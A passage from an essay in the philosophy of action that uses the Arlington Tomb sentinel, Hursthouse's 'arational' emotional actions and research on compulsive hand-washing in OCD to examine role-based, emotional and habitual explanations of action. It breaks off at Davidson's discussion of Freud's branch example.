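The man who counts blades of grass makes sense to us once we learn what he enjoys. At Arlington National Cemetery in Virginia, a soldier counts just as carefully for up to an hour at a time, but he does it because he is guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, not because he enjoys counting. According to the cemetery's *The Changing of the Guard*, the guard marches exactly 21 steps down a black mat behind the Tomb, turns to face east for 21 seconds, and then faces north for another 21. He then takes 21 steps back along the mat and repeats the process. He marches at 90 steps a minute, so each length takes 14 seconds, and he spends most of his watch standing still.

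Unlike Radio Man, the sentinel is not a stock example in the philosophy of action. None of the philosophers discussed below wrote about him, so we have to work out what their theories imply about his 21 steps.

### A passion for the number 21

Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about soldiers or ceremonies watches the guard. She counts, notices that everything he does comes in 21s, and concludes that he has a passion for the number. Her theory correctly predicts all his movements for the rest of the hour.

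Then a second man of about the same height arrives, and after some shouting he takes the first man's place on the mat and does exactly what he did. The first man walks off and shows no further interest in the number. The visitor now has to suppose that the second man shares the passion and, if she stays long enough, that everyone who takes a turn does too. That is nearly twenty people, since the guards work in three groups of about six. She must also suppose that each man's passion begins when he steps onto the mat and ends when he leaves it.

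She no longer needs these passions to explain the routine once somebody tells her that the men are sentinels and that the routine is part of their duties. Their role also explains behavior that a love of 21 could not. After turning, a sentinel moves his rifle to the shoulder nearest the visitors to show that he stands between the Tomb and any threat. He may also stop and speak to people in the crowd who laugh loudly.

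The man's role as a sentinel explains why he takes 21 steps, but not why the rules require 21 rather than 20. The cemetery says the number symbolizes the 21-gun salute, the highest military honour. A sentinel who forgot about the salute would still have a reason to take 21 steps, because he has orders to. He is unlikely to forget, though, since recruits have to memorize seven pages of the cemetery's history before they may walk.

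The men who perform the routine also see its point. Harlow and Hymel (2022), in *Guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier*, asked Staff Sergeant Chadwick Winget, who commands one of the groups, what a sentinel thinks about on the mat. He mentioned the angle of his rifle, counting his 21 seconds and keeping his walk smooth, and said that a good guard thinks about looking his best to honour the Unknowns. Anscombe would have accepted this, or simply "it's what a sentinel does", as an answer to "What for?". Foot thought a strange movement needs a special background before anyone can call it good, and the sentinel's role provides that background.

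### What moves him to do his duty

The rules alone can't explain why the sentinel marches. A tourist who read them would not start marching, and a sentinel who knew them by heart might still leave the post to smoke.

On the belief-desire model, the sentinel marches because he wants to do what his post requires and believes that it requires 21 steps. He doesn't have to enjoy it, because Davidson's pro attitudes include felt duties. He wants to take 21 steps in much the same way that the person who wants to be tolerant wants to keep quiet. He sees the steps as an instance of doing his duty, so he would lose interest in the number if his duty changed. The model easily explains the sentinel who slips away. He knows his orders as well as anyone but doesn't care enough about following them.

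The philosopher John Searle thought this gets the order of explanation wrong. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he distinguishes things that work because of their physical structure, such as shoes, from things that work only because people collectively accept them as having a certain status, such as a twenty-euro note, a president or a professor. The usual rule is that something *counts as* something else in a certain context, as a piece of paper counts as money. A status brings rights and duties, and Searle holds that once a person recognizes these, they give him reasons to act that don't depend on his desires.

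At the changing of the guard, the relief commander tells the sentinel on duty to pass on his orders. The sentinel replies, "Post and orders, remain as directed," and the newcomer says, "Orders acknowledged," and steps into position. The duty to march has passed from one man to the other, though neither man's desires need have changed in those few seconds. The newcomer might even have been keener to march while he was waiting indoors.

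Searle makes a similar point in *Rationality in Action* (2001) about a customer who orders a beer, drinks it, and then, when the bill comes, says he has looked for a desire to pay and can't find one. We would think he had misunderstood what he was doing when he ordered. Similarly, a sentinel who acknowledged his orders and then asked himself whether he felt like marching would have misunderstood what he had acknowledged.

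Searle allows that people who do their duty want to do it. Tuomela's (2002) review of Searle's *Rationality in Action* illustrates this with a promise. When someone recognizes that she has made a promise, that recognition produces a desire to keep it. The promise is the ground of this desire, even if she also wanted to make the promise. Similarly, the sentinel wants to march because he has to, which reverses the belief-desire model's explanation.

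Nagel had described desires of this sort in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He called a desire "motivated" if we arrive at it by considering reasons, and "unmotivated" if our deliberation starts from it. Hunger gives someone an unmotivated desire to eat. If she goes shopping today because she will otherwise be hungry tomorrow, her desire to avoid tomorrow's hunger may be motivated, because it comes from thinking about her future. Nagel was writing about prudence and concern for other people, but we can extend his account to the sentinel. On this account, the fact that he is on duty explains in the same way both why he marches and why he wants to march. Neither needs to come from an earlier desire to do his duty.

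Searle's and Nagel's views are compatible because they address different questions. Searle mainly traces a role-holder's reasons to a status that other people accept and that the role-holder has often taken on voluntarily. Nagel asks whether such reasons can move someone without the help of a prior desire. A person could accept Searle's account of the ceremony and still think that the reasons it gives soldiers will move only those who already care about their duties.

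Pigden makes a similar point about moral reasons. He imagines a rational mantis from Mars that knows it would be wrong to eat Pigden's brains, finds them delicious, and isn't moved by the knowledge. If such a creature is possible, seeing a reason is not enough to make one act on it. Nagel's allies can answer that the mantis isn't really rational, but Pigden objects that this makes their view true by definition. Tuomela has a related worry about Searle, who says at one point that recognizing a reason as valid guarantees acting on it. This seems to require far too much of recognition. It implies that the sentinel with the cigarette had not properly recognized his orders, even if he could recite them and felt guilty the whole time he was smoking.

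The belief-desire model runs a similar risk if it uses "want" in the wide sense. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* objects that a person may then examine her motives carefully, find no desire to do what the situation requires, and still be counted as having one because she acted. So "he wanted to do his duty" can become as empty as "he recognized his duty" if the marching itself is the only evidence we allow for it.

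Of the three accounts, the belief-desire model seems to deal best with the man who slips away, and Searle's with what happens at the changing of the guard. But we can make sense of the 21 steps without choosing between them. All three agree that, from the sentinel's point of view, what counted in favour of marching was that he was on duty and the duty requires it. They disagree about what else must be true of him for this to move him. Whether a desire could be part of someone's reason mattered a great deal in the paint drinker's case because he had nothing else to offer, whereas the sentinel can cite his duty.

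### Knowing what waiters do

The visitor who learns about sentinels can predict when this one will next turn without considering what he believes or wants. Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, argues that much of our everyday understanding of people is like this. Andrews thinks we rely much less on attributing beliefs and desires to people than philosophers often assume, and more on their moods, personalities and past behaviour, and on what someone in their position is supposed to do.

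Andrews deliberately uses ordinary examples: waiters bring our orders, drivers stop at stop signs, and people in cold countries put on a coat before they go out in winter. We don't notice that we expect these things until they fail to happen. If the food doesn't arrive, we start to wonder whether the waiter is too busy or has forgotten to place the order. The role that matters can change with the setting. Andrews describes a police officer who is also a mother. We would see her mainly as an officer when she is walking down the street in uniform, but mainly as a mother at her child's funeral.

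She also cites an experiment by the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues, who asked people to predict how many hours a student called Paul would train for his next track meet. The participants could first choose one piece of information. They were much more likely to ask how many hours he had trained for the last meet than how hardworking his best friend thought he was. This is evidence that we like to predict from habits. It doesn't show that the participants would have ignored Paul's desires, because they could not ask what he wanted.

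Andrews argues in *Reading people or reading minds* that we turn to beliefs and desires mostly when somebody does something abnormal and we want to explain or justify it. For example, nobody on the plaza wonders what the sentinel wants while he is marching. If he stopped after fifteen steps, people would first look for another rule that might cover it. They would often find one, since sentinels address the crowd two or three times on an average day, according to Harlow and Hymel. People would ask what was going on in his mind only if no rule seemed to explain what he did, for example if he laid his rifle on the mat and sat down.

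A defender of the belief-desire model can reply that explanations by role still assume that the person is willing to do what the role requires. "He's a waiter" explains why the man brings our soup only if he is willing to do a waiter's job. During a strike he is still a waiter, but he doesn't bring the soup. So an explanation by role seems to be a belief-desire explanation that omits the desire because it is too obvious to mention.

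This reply is partly right. Something about the waiter has to connect the rules to what he does, and if someone asks why he is working during the strike, we will have to say what it is. But we also assume that he is awake and knows where the kitchen is, and that doesn't mean we attribute these things to him every time we order lunch. Andrews makes a similar point against philosophers who regard such predictions as shortcuts derived from imagining ourselves in someone else's place. Young children can use some of these methods before they can pass the standard tests of that ability. Even if we tacitly assume that a waiter or a sentinel is willing, this is a very general assumption that we would make about anyone in the job, not a desire specifically about soup or the number 21.

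Andrews's examples are limited in a more serious way in what they show about rational explanation. She groups roles with stereotypes because both let us predict what strangers will do. But a role can also give the person in it something to act on. A sentinel turns after 21 steps because that is what sentinels are supposed to do. We might predict that a football player will do badly in a philosophy seminar, and we might occasionally be right, but nobody does badly in a seminar *because* football players are supposed to. A stereotype usually exists only in the observer's mind, and we can't learn from even an accurate one what the other person saw in his action.

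Habits are somewhere in between. Senior sentinels have walked the mat 800 to 1,000 times, and by then a guard may turn at the right moment with little thought. Habit helps him follow the rule, but the rule is still his reason for taking 21 steps. He can still say why he is there, and he would correct himself if he found that he had taken 22.

### Telling a role from a personal desire

A sentinel might really have a passion for the number 21, but on the mat he would look like all the others. To tell him apart, we would have to see what he does when his role and his passion would lead to different actions.

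We could begin with what a guard does off duty. Between walks, according to Arlington National Cemetery, sentinels study the cemetery's history, clean their weapons and help their colleagues get ready. If a guard also takes 21 steps to the car park and chews each mouthful 21 times, his role doesn't explain it. But a recruit who paces his bedroom at night may only be preparing for a test, which we can check by seeing whether he stops once he has passed.

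It would be more revealing to see how sentinels responded if the Army reduced the count to 19. A sentinel who marches because it is his duty would take 19 steps the next morning, while one attached to the number 21 would be tempted to add two small steps at the end. Merely regretting the change would prove little, because a sentinel might regret it on the grounds that 19 steps honour nobody, which is a thought about the routine's purpose. Smaller interruptions could also be informative. When it starts to rain, the sentinels send out somebody in a raincoat to replace the man on the mat. Most men would be glad to go in, but one who minded terribly about leaving a count unfinished would seem to have a personal interest in it.

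Finally, we could see how hard he tries when nobody is watching. This would expose a sentinel who mainly wants people to admire him, but not one with a passion for 21, who would count just as carefully alone. Sentinels stand watch at all hours and in any weather, so they had no crowd when the cemetery closed to visitors for two days in January 2026 because of extreme cold. They also have no crowd at night, when every walk lasts an hour, twice as long as a daytime walk in summer, according to *Changing of the Guard Ritual*, an older version of the cemetery's page. Even then, colleagues in the quarters below watch the plaza. A sentinel who was careful only when he thought they were looking might be afraid of his commander, which would give him a reason to do his duty, but a different one from Winget's.

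### The guard who loves the ritual

Sentinels are volunteers, and the role can't explain why any of them volunteered. Suppose one of them saw the changing of the guard when he was nine, thought it the most beautiful thing he had ever seen, and joined the Army to take part in it. He loves the slow turns and the silence. When he takes his 21 steps along the mat, he is following orders and also doing what he has wanted to do since he was a boy.

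The tests give mixed results for the guard. He practises his turns at home long after he has passed every examination, as someone with a standing interest would. If the Army changed the count to 19, he would obey, but he would grieve over the change. He is as careful at three in the morning as at noon, but his love of the ritual and his sense of duty would each lead us to expect that.

The sentinel has two reasons to march, and we can ask which one he acted on, as Davidson asked about the man who poisoned Charles. Sometimes we can tell. On a freezing night when he is ill and the ritual gives him no pleasure, he marches because he is on duty. If his commander lets him go in early and he asks to stay, he stays because he loves the ritual. On an ordinary afternoon, either reason would be enough, and he may be acting on both. He may not be able to say which mattered more, and it isn't obvious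 that there is a fact about which did.

The guard's desire and his role are also harder to separate as reasons than a love of 21 and a sense of duty would be. Pacing up and down his garden wouldn't satisfy him, because he wants to be the one who is really guarding the Tomb, and part of what he loves is that the steps are not up to him. We can't describe his desire without mentioning the role, so we can't explain his steps by the desire instead of the role. But if we mention only the role, we leave out why he is happy.

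## A defaced photograph and actions done out of emotion

In "Arational Actions" (1991), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse describes Jane, who hates Joan and, in a rage, gouges the eyes out of a photograph of her. Unlike a sentinel explaining why he takes 21 steps, Jane can't cite any orders or rule, and she doesn't imagine that Joan will feel it. Even so, most of us find Jane much less baffling than Radio Man.

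Hursthouse's other examples are mostly milder. People rumple a child's hair out of love, jump up and down for joy, and kick doors that won't shut. An ashamed woman covers her face in the dark, where nobody could see it. A grieving man rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. Hursthouse calls such actions "arational" because she thinks people usually have no reason, good or bad, for doing them.

### The three conditions

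Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, and *Emotional Actions Without Goals* (Wiegman 2020) both set out Hursthouse's conditions. An action is arational if:

- the agent does it intentionally;
- she doesn't do it for a reason, which for Hursthouse means that no true statement of what she was trying to achieve shows the favourable light in which she saw the action;
- she would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

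The second condition puts Hursthouse at odds with the guise of the good. It also excludes many emotional actions. Someone who runs from a bull in terror wants to stay alive and believes running will help, so he has an ordinary reason to run. A father who rumples his son's hair to let the boy know he loves him has a reason too. Hursthouse claims only that people often do these things without any such purpose.

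Bloom (2010), in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, denies that any action meets all three conditions. He argues that if an angry person has recognized her anger, she wants to express it and believes that what she is doing will express it, so she has a reason. If she has not recognized it, the anger moves her much as a reflex would, and she isn't acting intentionally. Neither half is convincing. Jane can know that she hates Joan without wanting to express it. And even if she has not recognized her hatred, she holds the photograph steady and aims for the eyes, which a reflex could not do.

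### Looking for the missing belief

Hursthouse argues against the belief-desire model, on which every intentional action has what Davidson called a primary reason. She agrees that Jane wanted to gouge out the eyes in the photograph. But Hursthouse can't find a belief that, together with this desire, would show what the gouging was for.

One candidate is the belief that damaging the photograph will hurt Joan. If Jane practised witchcraft, she would believe this, and we could explain her action as easily as the telephone in the rice. But in the example she doesn't believe it, and Bloom quotes Hursthouse's remark that the belief would have to be "something absurd". Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, makes the same point about someone who wants a broken refrigerator to work and kicks it, but doesn't think that kicking it will repair it.

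Hursthouse considers two less absurd explanations. Jane may want to express her hatred and believe that defacing the photograph will do so, or she may want pleasure and expect to get some from it. People sometimes act for these reasons, but Jane may be thinking only about Joan, not about her own feelings or how to improve them. If she feels better afterwards, her relief may be unexpected, like the tingle felt by Gosling's stretching man.

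Scarantino and Nielsen accept these arguments but point out that Hursthouse has not shown that no other belief-desire pair would explain the action. Jane's ordinary belief that the photograph is of Joan does seem to matter, because she would probably put it down if someone told her that it showed Joan's twin sister. So we can say that she wanted to gouge the eyes out of a picture of Joan and believed that this was one. That explains why she chose this photograph, just as the paint drinker's belief about the tin explained why he chose that tin. It doesn't explain why she wanted to damage a picture of Joan, and someone who jumps for joy may not have even this much of a reason.

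It is true that Jane wanted to gouge out the eyes in the photograph, but this adds little to the fact that she did it on purpose unless she also had a belief that explains more. Hursthouse thinks the best explanation we can give is that Jane was in the grip of hatred.

### She wanted to do just that

Michael Smith, who defended the dispositional theory of desire, replied to Hursthouse in "The Possibility of Philosophy of Action" (1998). He thought she had overlooked the most obvious pair of desire and belief. On his account, Jane wanted to gouge out the eyes in the photograph and believed that she could do so just by doing what she was doing. The belief is unusual because it doesn't connect the gouging with anything further she wants, but it does connect her desire with her hand movements. Smith can explain every action on Hursthouse's list in this way.

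Speaks raises two doubts about a reply of this kind. First, it isn't obvious that people always have such beliefs about their own movements. Second, on Davidson's theory, the belief and desire would show only that Jane moved her hand intentionally, not that she intentionally gouged out the eyes. Smith could answer the second doubt by adding that she believed gouging out the eyes to be gouging out the eyes. But as we saw with the paint drinker, a belief like that explains little.

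Smith admits that his explanation gives "very little illumination", because it leaves out why anyone would have such a desire. He therefore adds the emotion to it. He says that someone in the grip of grief is, by definition, disposed to think, want and do all sorts of things, such as cry, dwell on memories and hold close whatever reminds them of the dead person. On this fuller account, Jane's hatred explains her desire, and the desire and the belief explain what she did.

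The philosophers Kovach and De Lancey objected in 2005 that the desire and belief are now superfluous. If hatred disposes people to do such things, Jane's hatred is enough to explain her action. Smith has a fair answer. Jane's hatred may also make her hands shake, and we need some way to say that she does the gouging while the shaking just happens to her. Citing a desire and a belief is one way to draw that distinction, but it doesn't explain what appealed to her about the gouging.

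Scarantino and Nielsen illustrate this with a second widower, who also rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. He has a fetish for her clothing and feels no grief or any other emotion. He has the same desire as the grieving man and the same belief about how to satisfy it. We understand the two men quite differently, so our understanding of the grieving man must come from something other than this desire and belief.

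Smith would say that it comes from the origin of the desire. Scarantino and Nielsen reply that an emotion also affects *how* a person acts. In their example from DeLancey, a man is enraged at a vicious dog that attacked his daughter, and he keeps shooting it long after it is clearly dead. If he were acting on a desire to kill the dog, he should have stopped. Smith could say instead that the man wanted to shoot the dog and to keep shooting it. But then we are fitting the desire to his behaviour as we observe it, and the desire no longer helps us predict when he will stop.

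### A wish to hurt Joan herself

Peter Goldie's *Explaining expressions of emotion* (2000) agrees with Smith that a belief and a desire explain those expressions of emotion that are actions. Goldie adds that nobody genuinely expresses an emotion as a means to a further end, and that some expressive actions have a deeper explanation, because they also express a wish.

Scarantino and Nielsen describe how this works in Jane's case. Goldie calls a desire "primitively intelligible" if only the emotion it belongs to can explain it, and that explanation is enough. He doesn't think Jane's desire to damage a photograph is intelligible in this way. Her hatred instead makes intelligible a desire to scratch out Joan's own eyes. Jane is too civilized to do that, so she merely wishes for it, which means that she desires it and also imagines it happening. She acts out the wish symbolically by attacking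 the photograph, which stands for Joan.

Goldie's account improves on "she wanted to", because it explains why Jane went for the eyes and why she would lose interest in a picture of someone else. But as Kovach and De Lancey pointed out, Jane could imagine scratching out Joan's eyes and do nothing. To explain why she acts on the photograph, Goldie seems to need a further desire to damage it, which is the desire Smith started with. His account also doesn't cover someone who kicks a table in anger, since the table usually stands for nobody. Goldie concedes that Hursthouse's explanation is probably right in that case, and that the person is just venting anger on the nearest thing.

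Whether Goldie has given a rational explanation depends on what Jane is thinking. Suppose she thinks "take that, Joan" as she stabs the picture. She knows that Joan isn't hurt, but her reason for stabbing the picture is that it's as close to hurting Joan as she will let herself come. If she has no thought of this kind, the wish makes her action intelligible to us but not to her, as Sue's envy did when Sue threw stones at the boat.

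### What an emotion tells someone to do

In 2003, Sabine Döring compared emotions with perceptions. On her view, a frightened person sees what she fears as dangerous, and this gives her the aim of avoiding the danger. If she runs away, her fear explains why she runs and shows what she saw in favor of running. So Döring can explain flight rationally without adding a separate desire.

Döring doesn't claim to do the same for the photograph. Jane's hatred presents Joan as awful, but Jane may be unable to make Joan seem less awful to her. Grief presents a death as a loss, and nobody can undo that. Döring thinks that in such cases the feeling itself moves the person to act, without giving them a goal.

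Scarantino and Nielsen object that this doesn't explain why the feeling should move anyone to act. Feeling a ceiling fan blow air through one's hair, for example, need not make one do anything. They also think Döring is wrong about hatred, because it aims at hurting the hated person, not at changing how she appears. If they are right, Jane's hatred does give her an end, but gouging the photograph is no way to achieve it, so the earlier problem remains.

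Their own theory is that an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain goal, and that this tendency takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. The goal of love is closeness, and a father who rumples his child's hair gets closer to the child, so the action isn't pointless. The goal of shame is to hide, and it is so urgent that a person may keep covering her face even when it is too dark for anyone to see it.

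They think that when something blocks the goal, the tendency can come out in another form, which students of animal behaviour call displacement. A male stickleback that meets a rival at the border of their territories is inclined both to attack and to flee, but may start digging instead. Jane's scruples block her from attacking Joan, so she attacks something that represents her. A man who kicks a door after an upsetting call from his boss can't get at the boss either, but the door doesn't represent the boss.

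Scarantino and Nielsen conclude that "arational" is a misleading word, because they have found various reasons why people act in these ways. But in Alvarez's terms, many of these are reasons *why* people act, not reasons *for* which they act. They suggest, for instance, that someone who jumps for joy communicates a readiness to interact with others. That may be part of why people jump, but a woman who gets good news in an empty kitchen and jumps up and down isn't inviting anybody to join her. The stickleback has no view of what digging is for, and if the man who kicks the door is like the stickleback, we have explained the kick without giving it a rational explanation.

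### Doing justice to a situation

Most of these accounts assume that a person who acts for a reason is trying to achieve something. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* argues that some emotional actions have no goal, but leaves open whether people do them for reasons. Bennett (2021) argues in *The Problem of Expressive Action* that they often do.

Bennett's main example comes from Homer's *Iliad*. After Hector kills Patroclus, whom Achilles loved, Achilles kills Hector and repeatedly drags his body around the walls of Troy while Hector's father watches. Kovach and De Lancey would explain this by an automatic behaviour pattern that emotions trigger in people and other animals without any reasoning. Bennett objects that Achilles would then be as baffling as the man with the saucer of mud or Radio Man, but we don't find him baffling in that way. We may be horrified by what he does, but we can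 still imagine how it could have seemed the thing to do.

Bennett thinks this is because Achilles has "expressive reasons". A person performs an expressive action because it seems powerful enough to do justice to what has happened, not to change the situation. For Achilles, nothing less would have done justice to the death of Patroclus.

On this account, Jane gouges out the eyes because that seems to her the right response to someone as hateful as Joan. Her reason differs from the desire to express hatred that Hursthouse rejected. A woman with that desire is thinking about her own state of mind, while Bennett's Jane is thinking about Joan, just as Aristotle's man was thinking about the food and not about his desire for it. So Jane can have an expressive reason without planning to express herself.

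We could look for signs that a person is acting on such a reason. If Jane crumples the photograph, feels that this isn't enough, and smooths it out to start on the eyes, she seems to care whether the act fits its object. A man who kicks a door usually doesn't care about this. He would have kicked a chair if it had been closer, and it would be odd to say he chose the door as the right response to his boss.

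It is less clear that Bennett's argument from Achilles proves his conclusion. We may be able to imagine being Achilles because we have been in a rage ourselves and know what it makes people want to do. Anyone who has had an itch can imagine scratching it, but that doesn't show that people who scratch think scratching does justice to the itch. Our sense that we understand an emotional action from the inside could come from having felt the emotion ourselves, and we would still have to find out whether the person saw anything in favour of acting.

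Two women who tear up the same photograph of Joan may differ in whether they see any point in doing it. One says, while she is doing it, that Joan deserves nothing better. The other says that she lost her temper and the photograph was lying there. In fact, she would have torn up the newspaper if that had been on top. We can use the second woman's hatred to explain why she tore up the photograph that evening and so violently, and to predict that she will leave it alone once she has calmed down, even though she saw no more point in tearing it up than we do.

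## Compulsive hand-washing and the limits set by disorder

Someone who tears up a photograph in a rage will usually leave it alone once she has calmed down, but people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may repeat an action for hours while calmly saying that there is no need for it. A typical patient might be a librarian called Ruth, who washes her hands when she comes home from work. She soaps her fingers in a fixed order, rinses them and starts again. After forty minutes her husband asks whether they are still dirty. She says they have been clean since the first minute and that she would much rather be eating supper, but then she turns the tap back on.

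Clean hands are obviously good to have, but Ruth's washing is puzzling because her hands are already clean and she knows it. According to *Are clinical delusions adaptive?*, most people with OCD have good insight, meaning they regard their own behaviour as unwarranted and exaggerated. The article quotes the DSM-5, which defines obsessions as recurring thoughts, urges or images that the person experiences as intrusive and unwanted. It defines compulsions as repetitive behaviours or mental acts that the person "feels driven to perform", either in response to an obsession or according to rigid rules. This definition implies that Ruth feels driven to wash, but it doesn't specify what she hopes to get from washing, if anything.

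### Four explanations of the washing

There are at least four things we might say about her:

- She is afraid of contamination. Something on her hands might make her family ill, and she washes to remove it.
- She wants relief. Washing reduces her distress for a while, whatever she thinks about germs.
- Her hands don't feel right yet. She washes until they do, as someone might keep straightening a picture. Clinicians call this a "not just right" experience, and it need not involve any thought of danger.
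- She has a habit. Coming home and seeing the basin sets off the washing, which no longer serves any purpose of hers.

More than one of these explanations may be true, but we could begin to separate them if Ruth let us intervene. If she is afraid of germs, a laboratory report that her hands are free of them ought to help, at least for one evening. If she wants relief, anything else that calmed her would work as well as washing. If she is waiting for her hands to feel right, she should stop when they do, even if we point out a smear of ink on her thumb. If she washes out of habit, none of this should make much difference, but she might not start washing at all in an unfamiliar house where the bathroom was upstairs.

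The first three explanations are rational because each gives a point Ruth could see in washing. When she washes for relief, she is like Alvarez's listener, who plucked the loose thread so she could concentrate. A habit would also explain why Ruth washes, but it would not show any point she saw in it.

In *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, Gillan and Robbins (2014) call explanations that appeal to fear or relief "cognitive". On these accounts, Ruth washes on purpose, and her washing looks compulsive only to other people, who think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. For example, she might have an exaggerated sense of responsibility for her family's health, or believe that thinking about an illness is equivalent to causing it. Gillan and Robbins object that such accounts can't explain insight. A patient may know that flicking a light switch won't prevent a traffic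 accident, and still feel compelled to flick it.

This is a good objection to explanations by fear, but it is weaker against explanations by relief. A patient who will be miserable until she flicks the switch has a reason to flick it that doesn't depend on any belief about traffic. To find out whether compulsions are habits, we need evidence on whether people continue an action after they stop expecting to gain from it.

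### Avoiding a shock that can't come

The psychologist Claire Gillan and her colleagues have looked for such evidence in a series of experiments. They use "habit" narrowly, for a response that a stimulus triggers automatically whether or not the outcome still matters. Psychologists developed the test for such habits with animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should now press less. If it presses as much as before, its pressing has become a habit.

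This procedure, called outcome devaluation, tests the belief-desire model's assumption that a person will stop an action when she loses the desire or belief behind it.

Gillan's group first tested people with OCD on a version of the procedure that used rewards. In *Disruption in the balance between goal-directed behavior and habit learning* (2011), patients learned the right responses from feedback as well as healthy people did. But they knew less about what each response earned, and they were more likely to keep responding for outcomes that were no longer worth any points.

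People with OCD typically act to avoid something rather than to gain something, so Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, used electric shocks. Twenty-five patients and 25 people without the disorder wore electrodes on both wrists and learned to avoid a shock by responding correctly to a warning signal. After brief training of three trials per signal, both groups could hold back unnecessary responses. After another 30 trials per signal, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The two groups responded about equally often to the warning for the connected wrist, but the patients responded significantly more often than the comparison group to the warning for the disconnected wrist.

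The patients didn't seem to be more afraid. According to *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the two groups rated a shock as similarly likely and knew equally well which signal went with which shock. Their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, didn't differ either. But people who made unnecessary responses tended to report an urge to respond.

The same laboratory repeated the experiment with new participants in a brain scanner. In *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), 37 patients and 33 healthy people had 40 trials with each signal. A message then told them that they could no longer receive a shock to the left wrist and needed to avoid only the one to the right. Fifteen patients still responded at least once to the left-hand warning. As a group, the patients did so more often than the healthy participants,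 and those who felt a stronger urge responded more, with a correlation of about 0.67.

One unnecessary response is a low threshold for counting someone as having a habit, yet 22 of the patients didn't meet it. Either the habit theory is true of only some people with OCD, or a half-hour task with a warning signal is a poor guide to how someone behaves after years of compulsive hand-washing.

### The reasons patients gave afterwards

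At the end of the 2014 experiment, Gillan and her colleagues asked the participants why they had kept responding to the warning for the disconnected wrist. Gillan and Robbins report that many patients called it a habit, or used a similar word. Others gave a reason, such as thinking they could still get a shock. But moments earlier, the patients had rated a shock to that wrist as very unlikely. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* notes the contradiction and compares these beliefs with obsessions, which patients may also have despite knowing better.

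From this and other evidence, Gillan and Robbins propose that in OCD the urge may come before the fear. Ruth may find herself with an overpowering urge to wash and conclude that she must be afraid of something, whereas we naturally assume that she washes because she fears contamination. They compare this with a well-known experiment on how people sometimes change what they think when it conflicts with what they do. The participants did an extremely monotonous task, and some of them then had to tell newcomers that it was interesting. Those who had said so later rated the task more favourably themselves.

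If this happened to Ruth, "I'm afraid of germs" would be a sincere but false account of why she started washing this evening. It could still become true, because once she believes there is something to fear, the belief gives her a further motive to wash tomorrow. The belief also survives easily, since someone who always washes never finds out what would have happened if she hadn't. So her stated desire may begin as a way of making sense of her behaviour after the fact and later become one of its causes.

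People may also explain what they do by giving a reason that they once acted on but no longer do. When some patients said they might still get a shock, there had been real shocks a few minutes before, and everyone had responded during the training in order to avoid them. Similarly, Ruth may have started washing for a good reason, when her mother was ill and the doctors had warned of infection.

The patients' answers are only suggestive, and Gillan and Robbins describe this part of the study as exploratory. On a more generous interpretation, the patients might have thought a shock very unlikely but responded anyway as a precaution, much as people lock a door and then try the handle. Responding took almost no effort, and a shock is unpleasant. But the healthy participants could have taken this precaution just as easily, and they mostly didn't. It would also be odd for cautious people to neglect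 the wrist that was still connected. In the 2015 study, patients who responded more to the harmless warning tended, if anything, to respond less to the real one, although the link was too weak to rely on.

Relief is harder to rule out as a reason for responding. A patient might feel an urge to respond, find it unpleasant, and respond to get rid of it. Habit would explain the urge, just as iron deficiency can explain a craving for ice, but the patient would still have a reason for responding. None of the answers that Gillan and Robbins report mentions such relief, but the experimenters had removed only the threat of a shock and had no way to remove the urge.

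### Doubts about habit

Some doubts about the theory concern whether practice is the cause. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. The first used this avoidance task, once with shocks and once with a loud noise. The paper also points out that the 2015 study had no group with only brief training. We therefore can't tell from it whether the patients would have responded just as often to the harmless warning at the start.

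If practice isn't responsible, patients may have ordinary habits but too little control over them. The brain scans partly support this. Patients who kept responding had unusually high activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain region that earlier studies had linked with goal-directed action rather than with forming habits. In another experiment that Gillan and Robbins describe, people chose between pairs of wheels that offered different chances of winning points. There was no repeated response that could have become habitual, but patients still relied less than healthy people on comparing what each choice might bring.

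Other researchers doubt that compulsions create beliefs. *An Integrative Model for Understanding Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes the alternative view that compulsions only help to maintain beliefs that were there already. It also reports that healthy people who agreed to check things repeatedly for a week had more intrusive thoughts than people who didn't. In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment for OCD, a patient touches something that makes her want to wash, and then doesn't wash. Both the urge and the obsessive thoughts tend to fade. This doesn't show whether compulsions create beliefs, because Gillan's theory and the theory that Ruth is afraid both predict it. If Ruth is afraid, she would learn that nobody falls ill when she doesn't wash.

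Treating all of Ruth's washing as a habit also faces a simpler difficulty. In the experiments, a habit was one quick response to a signal, but Ruth washes for forty minutes. She fetches a new bar when the soap runs out, turns the tap with her elbow, and goes back to the left thumb if her husband interrupts her there. These are intelligent steps towards finishing the ritual, like Radio Man's journey to buy batteries. Habit may explain why she goes to the basin, and perhaps the order in which she washes her fingers, but it is a much less plausible explanation of everything she does there.

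### The man who went back for the branch

If Ruth washes on purpose and thinks that she shouldn't, we need to understand how someone can act for a reason and against her own judgement at once. Davidson discusses this in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), which appears in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). His main example comes from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and does the following:

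1. He picks up the branch and throws it into a hedge, because he thinks it may hurt somebody if he leaves it on the path.
2. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off and returns to the park, because he wants to remove this new danger.
3. He pulls the branch out of the hedge and puts it back on the path.

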